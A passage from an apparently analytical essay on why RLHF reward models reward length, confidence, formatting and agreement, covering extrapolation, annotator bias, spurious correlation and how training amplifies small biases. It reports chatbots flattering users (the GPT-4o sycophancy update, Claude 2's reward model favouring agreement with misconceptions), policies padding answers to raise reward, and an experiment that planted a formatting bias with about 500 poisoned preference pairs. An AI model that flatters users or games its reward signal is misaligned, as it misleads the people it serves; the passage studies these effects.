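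The networks therefore extended straight-line relations well, provided the training data covered enough directions, and failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The square root is relevant to answer length because people plausibly care less about each extra word as an answer grows. Suppose the true value of an answer is the square root of its length, and a network learns this correctly up to 600 words, then continues in a straight line at the slope it has reached. It would overrate a 2,400-word answer by about 25 percent. Xu and colleagues trained their networks on single targets with a squared-error loss, not on pairs, so a score can keep rising beyond the training range without any contrast with rejected answers or anything else like an S−.

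A network of this kind might also fail to reproduce a peak that the likelihood calculation puts in the right place. In the version with a spread of 60, the score is still rising at 280 words, and few training answers are longer than that. The network's score would probably keep rising past the peak at 314 words.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested models, including a small transformer that classified Amazon reviews, on eight datasets with high-dimensional inputs such as photographs. As the test inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved closer to a constant. This constant was usually near the best guess one could make without seeing the input, such as the average label.

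They traced this to signals that fade inside the network. Training tunes each layer to a fairly narrow set of patterns. An unfamiliar input matches few of them, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants determine the output. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to fool the network, were among the exceptions. This matters for reward models because a policy in training also searches for inputs that score well, though less directly.

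If a reward model behaved this way, its score would keep rising for answers somewhat beyond the chosen ones and then drift back, like the similarity learner's. But adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so the finding doesn't determine the score at which the model would level off, or whether a very strange answer would score higher or lower than an ordinary one.

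It is also unclear whether a long answer is unfamiliar to a reward model. Kang and colleagues made inputs unfamiliar by adding noise, rotating digits or switching from photographs to sketches. A 2,000-word answer in ordinary English may fall outside a reward model's preference data but still resemble much of the text its underlying language model was trained on earlier. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild (2025) showed that transformers trained on short inputs for one task and longer inputs for a related task could handle longer inputs on the first task too. Their tasks were arithmetic, text manipulation and mazes, which are very different from judging answers. Still, a reward model trained on long essays might apply what it learned from them to a long reply about tomatoes. Then the range of lengths it was trained on for one kind of prompt would understate its effective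 training range.

#### The ceiling on a reward model's score

The final layers of a reward model put a limit on any rise. As Lambert describes, developers usually produce the score with a small linear head, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final hidden state. Just before that step, the usual architecture applies a layer norm, an operation that rescales those numbers to a fixed overall size. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models from the inside, writes the result as

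$$r = w \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h) + b,$$

where h is the final hidden state, w holds the weights and b is a constant. In the widely used Skywork reward model that Nadaf examined, h has 4,096 numbers. After normalisation, and with any fixed multipliers folded into w, the length of this list as a vector is at most √4096, or 64. A weighted sum can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$b - 64\lVert w \rVert \;\le\; r \;\le\; b + 64\lVert w \rVert.$$

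No answer can score above that ceiling, whatever its length, so scores from a reward model of this design can't keep rising in a straight line forever the way the likelihood learner's do.

The ceiling may be too high to matter. The score depends on the angle between the normalised state and w. If ordinary good answers reach a tenth of the maximum, the score's height above b could still grow tenfold before reaching the limit, and a policy might never get that far. The ceiling also depends on training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats reward-model training, in a simplified setting, as logistic regression on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. The loss then approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so longer training raises the ceiling along with the scores of ordinary good answers.

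Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove a more general result in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. In an infinitely wide network trained to convergence, a single layer norm anywhere keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without a layer norm, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their experiments with small networks and one input variable, the outputs of networks without a layer norm continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, as Xu and colleagues had found, while the outputs of networks with one soon levelled off.

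Ziomek and colleagues then trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins larger than any in the training set. On these larger proteins, networks with a layer norm explained about 50 percent of the variation, compared with 31 percent for networks without one. The two did almost equally well on proteins of familiar sizes. Levelling off gave better predictions in this test, but they note that it may not always do so, since some trends do continue. Their proof also assumes a squared-error loss and depends on how training proceeds. They show that other settings of the same network could fit the data just as well and still produce unlimited outputs.

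Large transformers contain layer norms throughout, so given this work, the most natural expectation is that a reward model's scores plateau at some unknown distance from the data. This differs from both the similarity learner's peak and the likelihood learner's line. An extremely long answer would keep whatever advantage it had gained, without gaining more.

The most direct evidence so far from inside a reward model shows no plateau, but it covers only a short range. Nadaf extracted directions in the hidden state that correspond to concepts such as agreement, verbosity and confidence, then added varying amounts of each and recorded the score. In the Skywork model, the score rose almost linearly, by about 0.9 points per unit of verbosity and 1.0 per unit of agreement. In a second model, ArmoRM, the effects were roughly a hundredth of that size, and more verbosity slightly lowered the score.

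I would be wrong to read the Skywork lines as a taste for wordiness.

 

Adding the direction for hedging raised the score almost as much as adding the direction for confidence, although the two are opposites, so the directions probably share something more general. When Nadaf tested longer versions of answers with the same content, the Skywork model scored them lower, though this test used only three pairs. Changing the hidden state is evidently not equivalent to lengthening the answer. The linear head is simple, but the layers beneath it determine how a longer text changes the head's input.

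### Why a chosen answer is not an S+

The pigeon's rewarded colour (S+) brought food regardless of which other colours the bird saw, whereas an answer is "chosen" only relative to the answer it was compared with. A 200-word answer may be chosen over a 150-word one but rejected in favour of a 250-word one, so the same answer can appear in the data under both labels.

Suppose answers of 150, 200 and 250 words are equally common, and people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with each extra word adding 0.02 points to an answer's real score. Against answers of the other two lengths, the 250-word answers win 81 percent of the time, the 200-word answers 50 percent and the 150-word answers 19 percent. The 200-word answer is therefore an S− as often as it is an S+. A reward model that fits these pairs learns to score longer answers higher, which matches people's preferences over this range.

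A model trained to predict whether an answer won, without regard to its opponent, would come closer to the pigeon's situation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds that an answer beats a random opponent are at least its Bradley–Terry score minus a constant. But unlike its Bradley–Terry score, an answer's overall record depends on the opponents it faced.

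This difference affects even the similarity learner, which otherwise behaves much like Spence's animals. For example, it might learn from three pairs, in which 200 words beats 150, 250 beats 200 and 300 beats 250. With a strong penalty, the pairs carry nearly equal weight, so the humps at 200 and 250 words, each added once and subtracted once, nearly cancel. This leaves a score close to k(x,300) − k(x,150), which rises all the way from 150 to 300 words. It peaks about two words beyond 300, whereas a single pair produced an overshoot of 27 words, so a consistent chain of pairs almost removes the overshoot.

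*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) assumes that an annotator picks between two answers in proportion to how much they like each, which is the Bradley–Terry model in another form. The best reward function is then the logarithm of the annotator's preferences, up to a constant. In a one-dimensional example, the trained function came to match those preferences as the number of pairs grew. The formula doesn't depend on the rejected answers, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, changing which alternatives the annotator sees leaves the score unchanged at every length the data cover, whereas changing the S− in Hanson's experiment moved the peak.

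On this view, peak shift in a reward model would result from limited data or a limited model, and would be most likely at the edge of the training range, where both limits apply. Within that range, a score that rises with length may accurately reflect what annotators chose. Whether it stays accurate beyond the range depends on what people think of longer answers, which cannot be determined from the learner alone.

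The analogy is closer when chosen and rejected answers come from separate sources. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can do this deliberately by taking the chosen answers from a good generator and the rejected ones from a bad one. If a strong model tends to write 200 words and a weak one 150, a 200-word answer is nearly always the chosen one, much like an S+. When both answers come from the same policy and a person picks between them, a 200-word answer can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

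### A strict and a loose sense of peak shift

People who attribute a reward model's higher scores for longer answers to peak shift may be using the term in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, the score peaks a little beyond the chosen answers, on the side away from the rejected ones, and then declines. In the loose sense, some answers beyond the chosen ones score higher than the chosen ones, whether or not the score declines further out.

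The similarity learner satisfies both definitions. The likelihood learner with equal spreads satisfies only the loose one, as would a network that extends a straight line or levels off above the chosen answers. The likelihood learner with a rejected spread of 60 produces a peak and a decline, but through correct inference rather than a similarity gradient. Annotators who really do prefer answers of about 300 words could produce the same curve. So the strict pattern is better evidence of Spence's mechanism than the loose one, but it isn't proof.

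Used loosely, to mean that scores keep rising without a later decline, "peak shift" describes the scores but doesn't identify their cause, unless the rise also depends on the rejected answers in the way that Spence's account requires. The same rise would be expected if annotators like long answers, if length merely accompanies good answers in the data, or if a ReLU network is trained without rejected answers. The loose use is still reasonable, because Ghirlanda and Enquist found that responses often keep rising along intensity dimensions, and length is more like loudness than like hue. Requiring a decline would hold reward models to a standard that many animals don't meet.

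Some features also reach their maximum before the score could start to decline. An answer can keep getting longer up to the limit of what the model can read, but it can't express more than complete certainty or put more than all of its text into bullet points. If the chosen answers already express 90 percent certainty and the score would peak at 110 percent, the score rises all the way to 100 percent, just as it would if it had no peak.

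## Annotator bias in preference labels

A reward model may favour long or emphatic answers simply because the people who labelled its training pairs favoured them. Suppose annotators judge an answer by its quality q, as the designers understand quality, and also give it a small bonus b for each unit of some feature f, such as a word of length:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(q(A) - q(B) + b\,[f(A) - f(B)]\big)$$

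This is a Bradley–Terry model with the score q + bf. A reward model with enough data will learn that score, including the bonus. If b is 0.002 points per word, an answer that is 100 words longer but otherwise equal wins 55 percent of the time, and a reward model that adds 0.2 points for those words accurately reflects the annotators' choices. Peak shift would add a further bonus that is not in those choices.

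### When a preference counts as a bias

Annotators can reward the same feature for different reasons. A mistaken annotator wants the true answer but cannot identify it, so they trust the one that sounds sure. A hurried annotator could identify it but instead takes length or tidy headings as a sign of effort. Other annotators like long, warm or neatly formatted answers, and would still choose them with all the facts and enough time.

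"Bias" is plainly the right word for the choices of mistaken or hurried annotators, who would choose differently with better information or more time. It is less clearly right for annotators who like the feature. If the chatbot's users share their taste, the reward model has learned a real preference, and calling it a bias only means that the designers wanted something else. If the users don't share it, the fault is that the developers chose annotators who don't represent them.

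Tastes vary widely between groups of annotators. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. They did this for seven datasets. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were preferred 14 percentage points less often. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers were preferred 8 points more often. But in PRISM, where people discussed contested subjects such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions were preferred 8 points less often. Developers commonly mix such datasets, and so train the reward model on contradictory tastes.

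Annotators also disagree within a dataset. In Community Alignment, another collection of conversations about values, answers in paragraphs won 48 percentage points less often than answers in bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of the annotators prefer paragraphs. A reward model that favours bullet points would match the preferences of most annotators but not of this minority.

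### Length and formatting

On average, annotators modestly prefer longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which a language model labelled pairs by the rule "prefer the longer answer". Its labels matched 57.1 percent of the human choices in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and 57.7 percent in PRISM, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words.

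Longer answers may win because they contain more information, so a count of wins can't establish a bias toward length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate style from substance in the Chatbot Arena votes. The site ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength. LMSYS, which ran the site, added terms for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold text. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by that much wins about 56 percent of votes between otherwise equal chatbots. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because answers with lists tend to be longer.

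The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational and may not fully separate length from quality. For example, step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

An experiment with lawyers comes closer to isolating length. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model produce legal work at three levels of quality for 30 tasks. Practising lawyers picked the better of two versions 66.9 percent of the time, but the better version was also longer in 99.3 percent of the comparisons. The team therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons, keeping the excellent version but replacing the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3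 to 43.7 percent.

The excellent version was originally 20.3 points above an even split, and after the reversal it was 6.3 points below. If being longer helps it as much as being shorter hurts it, quality accounts for about 7 points of the original lead and length for about 13, or roughly two thirds. Yang and colleagues warn that the length effect need not be bias, since careful legal work often takes more words. The longer replacements may also have gained some substance.

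The lawyers seem to have responded to which version was longer, not to how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, they preferred the better version 64 percent of the time when the gap was smallest (under about 340 words) and 66 percent when it was largest (over about 960). A reward model trained on such choices would still learn a score that rises steadily with length. Suppose annotators compare answers of 200, 400 and 600 words equally often and pick the longer one 60 percent of the time, whatever the gap. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits this exactly. The best fit puts each length about 0.27 points above the one before, which predicts that 600 words beats 200 words 63 percent of the time. The reward model slightly exaggerates the annotators' preference between the extremes, but only because Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent a preference that ignores the size of the gap.

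Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that some annotators gave longer answers higher ratings until the answers became repetitive. A reward model that learned this pattern accurately, without any peak shift, would give its highest score to answers of intermediate length.

In medicine, the preference for longer answers can conflict with safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the rejected ones, and that answers with higher Bradley–Terry preference scores tended to be rated lower on safety-critical criteria.

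### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues also ran an experiment on confident answers. They gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared these answers with ones written without such an instruction. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, another looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The three researchers then checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

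| Tone requested | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. They flagged more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

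These crowdworkers were probably limited more by time than by their ability to check facts. Their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair, and median earnings of over £13 an hour imply that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Readers can spot a short answer or a bad sentence immediately, but they have to work to find a false statement.

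Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality in their experiment. It is unclear which caused the other, since good answers may sound assured because they are good. They also compared Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, with a model trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The two models differed in other ways too, so this is only preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible.

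### Agreement and flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early study of sycophancy, the usual term for telling users what they want to hear, including agreeing with their mistakes. The team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 answer pairs from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3 percent of human choices on new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful answers.

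Sharma and colleagues then tested people directly with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed and an answer that corrected the user and explained why. The study deliberately kept the crowdworkers from looking anything up, so they could choose wrongly by mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

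The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the agreeing answer 45 percent of the time. The drop from 95 percent suggests that much of the first result came from a preference for fuller answers. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because the team had generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest.

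A cheerful tone also helps, though less than length does. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the Chatbot Arena analysis to tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. But after controlling for length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. This result concerns cheerfulness, which is not the same as flattery. Visitors also preferred very negative answers to neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

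OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update that made GPT-4o flattering. One involved users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and others involved memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". If so, users may have liked flattery all along, and the model may have flattered them more because their clicks now counted for more. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the changes.

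OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users had responded well. These users had not made a factual mistake and were not necessarily in a hurry. "Bias" still seems a fair word, because OpenAI's published guidelines discourage sycophancy and because people may enjoy an answer that serves them badly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

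Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person often holds the belief in question. They do not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do come from users judging answers to their own prompts, whereas the crowdworkers in the misconception experiment judged answers meant for someone else.

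### How a small bias becomes a large one

Most of these preferences shift choices by only a few percentage points, but training on them can change a policy a great deal. This is because training, if fully successful, reweights each answer in proportion to e^{r/β}, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the original answers have an average length of 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, in a bell curve, and that the score rises by 0.002 points per word, as in the example of the faithful reward model. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the frequency of each length L by e^{0.04L}. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves it sideways without changing its width:

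$$e^{-(L-200)^2/(2\cdot 60^2)} \cdot e^{0.04L} \;\propto\; e^{-(L-344)^2/(2\cdot 60^2)}$$

The average length rises by 60² × 0.002/0.05, or 144 words, to 344. Annotators would choose a 344-word answer over an equally good 200-word one only 57 percent of the time. The new average is longer than 99 percent of the original answers, but about 80 in 10,000 of those answers would still be longer than 344 words, so the reward model doesn't have to extrapolate to produce this change.

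A bias and a penalty each ten times as strong would give the same result, because the result depends only on their ratio. If the developers start again from the trained policy, collect new pairs from it and find the same bias, a second round raises the average length further, to 488 words.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g be any measurable property of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. In the notation used here, training changes the average of g by

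$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

with the covariance and the average on the right taken over the original policy's answers. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. A property becomes more common if the original policy's high-scoring answers already tend to have it. When the penalty is strong, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. For the length example this gives 0.002 × 60²/0.05, which is again 144 words. The approximation happens to be exact there because the score is a straight line and the lengths follow a bell curve.

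The change in a property that an answer either has or lacks also depends on how common the property was at the start. Suppose 10 percent of the original answers flatter the user and flattery adds 0.1 points to the score, so that a flattering answer wins 52.5 percent of choices against an otherwise equal one. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or 7.4, and the share of flattering answers rises from 10 to 45 percent. If only one original answer in a thousand had been flattering, the share after training would still be below 1 percent.

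Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's score back to the labels using pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. They average the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators correctly, agreeing answers have the higher average score exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even if annotators choose agreement most of the time. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is obvious. They then choose agreement 54 percent of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would make the policy a little less sycophantic.

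The team tested this account on public reward models, using questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The team then had another model answer each question several times and kept the highest-scoring answer. As the number of attempts grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others.

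Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results with the Claude 2 reward model. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting an answer the user had suggested and repeating the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, repeating the user's mistakes and slanting feedback towards the user's tastes both became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

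The proofs by Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with unlimited data and no limits on what it can learn. Peak shift can't occur in such a model, so the proofs don't rule it out in real reward models. They do show that a chatbot's behaviour can change a lot without peak shift.

### Different score curves, similar answers

If a chatbot writes much longer answers after training, that is weak evidence that the reward model's score keeps rising with length. In the 344-word example, the average trained answer would still be within a word of 344 if the score rose by 0.002 points per word up to 500 words and then levelled off or fell, because almost none of the chatbot's answers are longer than 500 words.

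Even a score with a nearby peak can produce the same average. Suppose the score is a parabola that peaks at 400 words, 0.71 points above its value at 200. With the same starting policy and penalty, the average is again 344 words. The lengths would vary less, with a standard deviation of 32 words instead of 60, but this difference is of little use unless researchers know the original length distribution and the penalty precisely.

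Best-of-N sampling provides even less information because it uses only the order of the scores. If the score depends only on length and always rises with it, the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the original policy averages about 306 words, whether the score rises steeply, gently or more and more slowly.

Exaggerated chatbot output is weak evidence about the shape of the reward model's scores, because it shows only that longer or more flattering answers tended to score higher among those the policy was already producing.

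## Spurious correlation in preference data

A reward model can come to favour long answers even if none of its annotators care about length. This happens when the answers they prefer for other reasons also tend to be longer, and the model relies on this spurious correlation. It differs from annotator bias, where the scores reflect a preference that the annotators really have.

### Two raters with the same labels

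Suppose two people rate answers to practical questions. One values only completeness and adds 0.8 points for each relevant fact. The other values length itself and adds 0.02 points per word. In the answers they see, every fact takes 40 words and there is no padding. An answer with two more facts is 80 words longer, and both raters give it 1.6 points more, so each picks it 83 percent of the time. We could not tell which rater had labelled such pairs, however many we had.

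A counterfactual pair would distinguish the two raters. If someone pads an answer with 80 words that add no facts, the first rater picks the padded version 50 percent of the time and the second picks it 83 percent of the time. Developers can add such pairs to the training data, but ordinary preference data contain few of them. Without them, a reward model could add points for facts, for words or for a mixture, and fit either rater's labels equally well. A model that adds points for words would correctly represent the second rater's preferences but not the first's.

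Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it makes no difference to the average true value of an answer once the prompt and all the other features on a list are fixed. For the first rater, length is spurious if the list includes completeness, but relevant if the list contains only length and formatting, because length then carries the information about completeness. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends partly on what else researchers measure. Lamparth and colleagues also cite evidence that some of the link between length and score reflects real information, so length is rarely purely spurious in practice.

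Real answers don't follow the 40-word rule exactly. Some long ones are padded and some short ones are complete, so the two raters would sometimes disagree. Given enough pairs on which they disagree, a model that could detect both length and completeness perfectly would learn which one mattered to the rater.

### Why training favours features that are easy to detect

A reward model can register length almost exactly, but its estimate of how many relevant facts an answer contains will often be wrong. Suppose the difference in facts between two answers follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2. The difference in length is 40 words per fact, plus or minus some padding with a standard deviation of 40 words. The model's own count of the difference in facts has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate of the true difference is then

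$$\hat{d} = 0.17\,m + 0.67\,\frac{\ell}{40},$$

where m is the model's count and ℓ is the difference in words. Length gets four times the weight of the count, although the rater cares only about facts. A reward model that scored answers this way would add a little over 0.01 points per word, more than half of what the rater who likes length would add. If the error in the count shrinks to 0.25 facts, the weights become 0.93 for the count and 0.06 for length.

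Using length this way makes the predictions more accurate as long as new answers resemble the old ones. It fails when longer answers no longer tend to contain more relevant facts. Training a policy is likely to cause this, because padding an answer is easier than finding another relevant fact.

The way neural networks learn adds to the effect. Training usually begins with small weights on the model's internal features and changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between chosen and rejected answers. Suppose length and completeness predict the labels equally well, but the model's internal numbers for length are three times as large. If both weights start at zero, the weight on length is three times the weight on completeness after the first step. The weight on length also multiplies numbers three times as large, so length contributes nine times as much to the score.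 The pairs that the model already ranks correctly because of length then have a smaller loss and change the weights less, so they do less to increase the weight on completeness.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found signs of this when they followed individual preference pairs through several passes of training. For most pairs, the model's scores for the two answers stayed close together, so it had learned little from them. Where the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher. The longer answer also scored higher in the great majority of pairs that the model got confidently wrong.

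### Length in early reward models

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one less helpful. The table shows the correlations between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt.

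| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the longer answer" matches the label | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model matches the label | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same, after balancing the data by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward model matches the label, after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, length predicted the preference labels poorly, yet it accounted for roughly half of the variation in the reward model's scores. Each extra word may still have raised the score only slightly. The model matched only 61.5 percent of the labels, so it may have learned little besides length, in which case even a small effect per word could account for most of the variation in its scores.

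To balance the data, the team discarded pairs until the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. This removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, with some loss of accuracy, but hardly changed the correlation on RLCD. The RLCD model may have relied on something that correlates with length, such as detail. Peak shift along length is an unlikely cause of the remaining correlation, because after balancing, the chosen answers were on average no longer than the rejected ones.

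Singhal and colleagues then trained policies against the original reward models. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the scores rose. When the team compared only answers of similar length, 2 percent of the increase in score remained on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. It gave the highest reward at a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and less to shorter or longer answers. On WebGPT, simulated judges built from OpenAI models preferred answers from the policy trained on length alone to the original policy's answers 56 percent of the time. For the policy trained on the reward model, the figure was 58 percent. The corresponding figures were 59 and 58 percent on Stack, and 64 and 63 percent on RLCD.

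The judges can't have preferred answers for their length alone. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original policy, the win rate was only 48 percent on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the policy trained on length. They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented empty repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rates for training on length alone fell to 53 and 51 percent. On this reading, length tracked quality only while the penalty limited how the policy could lengthen its answers.

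The team acknowledges that the judges may have favoured length themselves, so the experiment can't establish what people wanted. It does suggest that training with these reward models improved the policies little more than training with a length target could. These reward models are old, and some recent ones penalise long answers instead.

### Formatting from a few hundred pairs

Formatting allows a closer comparison between preference data and what a reward model learns from them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed a feature, such as bold text, from answers that contained it and left the rest unchanged, making 200 pairs for each feature. One of the models they tested was FsfairX, a public reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. The table compares FsfairX's choices with how often each feature appears in its training data.

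| Feature | Chosen answers with it | Rejected answers with it | Version with the feature wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| List | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15% |

In every row, the model favoured features that were more common among the chosen answers and penalised those that were more common among the rejected ones. It penalised exclamation marks and emojis, so it had not learned a general preference for emphasis. The win rates are a poor measure of how strong these preferences are, because the two versions in each pair are otherwise identical and a bonus of a hundredth of a point would decide every pair.

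Zhang and colleagues also planted a bias. They removed all answers with bold text or lists from preference data, then added pairs in which the version with bold text or a list was always chosen. When pairs with lists made up 0.7 percent of the data, the win rate for lists rose from 51 to 77.5 percent. The same proportion of pairs with bold text raised the win rate for bold from 57.5 to 88 percent. The starting data held at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 percent is at most about 500 pairs.

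So few pairs were enough because the rest of the data contained no evidence about lists or bold text. In a Bradley–Terry fit, only pairs that differ in a feature directly affect its weight. If the chosen response has the feature in all of them, a larger weight always fits better, whether there are 500 such pairs or 500,000.

But the experiment is flawed as evidence for spurious correlation, because the planted pairs differed only in the feature, so nothing else could have been the reason for the label. An annotator who loved lists would have produced the same labels, so the experiment simulates annotator bias instead.

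The reward model's slight preference for bold text before the planting (57.5 percent) is harder to explain. An unbiased model would stray that far from 50 percent in about 3 tests out of 100, so the preference may be chance. If it isn't, it probably came from the underlying language model, since the preference data contained no bold text. The absence of bold text also rules out peak shift along that feature as the cause.

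### When the chatbot supplies the correlation

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) separate the two explanations more cleanly in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a small language model to give two kinds of answer about equally often when a prompt contained the phrase "can you": good answers that included the word "AI", and poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, ranked four answers to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the chosen answer contained "AI" in 41 percent of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1 percent. With human labellers, the figures were 36 and 1.3 percent.

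Given two versions of an answer that differed mainly in whether they contained "AI", GPT-4.1 picked the one without it 79 percent of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels scored the version with "AI" higher 77 percent of the time, and the word raised the score by 0.6 points on average. Annotator bias cannot explain this result, because the reward model learned the opposite of GPT-4.1's preference.

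Reinforcement learning against this reward model then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19 to 100 percent, partly because the reward model scored answers higher for containing the word. But the policy's better answers also contained it, so a reward model that scored only quality would have favoured those answers too. Hahm and colleagues tested each cause separately.

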